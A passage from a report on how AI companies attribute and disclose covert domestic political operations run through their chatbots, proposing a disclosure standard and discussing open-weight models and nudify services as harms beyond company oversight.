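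| OpenAI, "Tech and Tariffs", 2026 | Users whose language resembled that of China's security officials; exact employer unknown | None identified |
| Anthropic, fake personas, 2025 | A commercial service, not named | Several paying clients, not named |

OpenAI named the firm but not the client in the Philippines, and described the type of client but not the firm in "Data Center Bandwagon". Readers can't tell whether it withheld the missing names or never knew them. It also doesn't explain how sure it has to be to write "likely". However, it did state that it could not establish where the "Tech and Tariffs" users worked, so readers know what it couldn't determine in that case.

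In a January 2025 account of how hostile groups used Gemini, Google's threat analysts instead sorted the groups mainly by the government behind them, chiefly Iran, China, North Korea and Russia. This works for foreign espionage, but a marketing firm in Manila or Patna working for a local politician doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

### A minimum standard for suspected domestic clients

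A common standard would make these reports easier to compare. When an AI company bans accounts for covert political work within one country, it should do the following:

1. Describe what the accounts produced, when, in which languages and how far it spread.
2. Name the operator only if at least two kinds of evidence agree, and at least one of them is something other than the users' own words. A company payment card and log-ins from the firm's office would be enough.
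3. Say whether there was no sign of a client, an unknown client, a known type of client or an identified one.
4. Name the client only at about 95% confidence, and define words such as "likely" as percentages.
5. Give anyone it intends to name five working days to reply, and publish the reply.
6. Say which politicians the content favoured, and state that benefiting from it doesn't prove involvement.

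The 95% threshold is hard to meet. Suppose the editor types "this is for the governor's office" and such statements are true half the time. To become 95% confident, the company needs further evidence that is nineteen times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. A payment from the governor's office might meet that test. A sales pitch with the governor's photograph on it would not, because firms prepare pitches for people who have never hired them. Under this standard, OpenAI would have had to say whether it knew the High Five client's name, but it could have published the name only if it had such evidence.

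Privacy is a serious objection because people type confidential things into chatbots, including legitimate campaign plans. The standard would apply only to accounts the company has already banned for deception, and the company would publish a summary instead of transcripts and leave out junior staff. Companies already keep some of this material. Meta's terms for developers, archived by ConductAtlas, allow it to retain content that its systems flag as a possible violation. A disclosure rule therefore needn't require companies to collect more data, although it could tempt them to search political users' accounts more often than others'.

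A rival could also cause a false accusation deliberately by opening an account, typing the governor's name into a hundred prompts and waiting for the company to publish its findings. This would cost a few dollars, so the company should never name a client on the basis of what users have typed. A patient rival could also fake an invoice, and an innocent politician may not be able to disprove it in five days. The company should correct its mistakes as prominently as it published the accusation, and let vetted researchers examine the evidence.

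Political pressure is the hardest problem to solve. A government could push a company to expose the opposition's marketing firms and stay silent about its own. Governments are also customers. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some of them, and OpenAI allows case-by-case exceptions for approved partners. A company could reduce the pressure by publishing every government request to investigate a domestic operator, and by keeping the staff who sell to governments out of decisions about whom to name. It should also decide in advance when to publish names. During an election campaign, it could warn platforms and name a proven operator at once, but wait until after the vote to name a client who wouldn't have enough time to reply.

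### What open-weight models and "nudify" tools put beyond reach

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Once they do, its developer can't refuse their requests, see their prompts or ban them, and they can usually switch off any watermark. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model designed to run locally, under a permissive licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbids fake engagement, but the company is unlikely to catch someone who breaks it on a private computer.

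OpenAI reported that a Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on the operators' own machines. Yet the operators it banned in 2026 had used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China, and OpenAI could not say why they chose it. Marketing firms probably care about convenience and quality too, so commercial AI companies will go on catching some operators, especially the less careful ones.

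"Nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, are often small websites or chatbots on messaging apps. Their owners profit from the abuse and have no reason to refuse requests, mark files as AI-generated or publish reports. Customers need no technical skill. In 2023, teenagers in Rio de Janeiro allegedly made fake nudes of their classmates, according to Global Voices. Someone could do the same to a reporter without having a political client or using a marketing firm.

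InternetLab recommends that Brazil classify sexual deepfakes made without consent as an "excessive risk" and prohibit the use of AI to make them. A ban would not remove models that people have already downloaded, but it would give the authorities a clearer basis for acting against businesses that sell these deepfakes. The businesses depend on payment companies, web hosts, app stores and advertising platforms, any of which can cut them off. They may also keep customer records, so if police seized a nudify site's server, its payment list could identify whoever ordered a fake of a journalist, even though the site's owner would never have reported the order.
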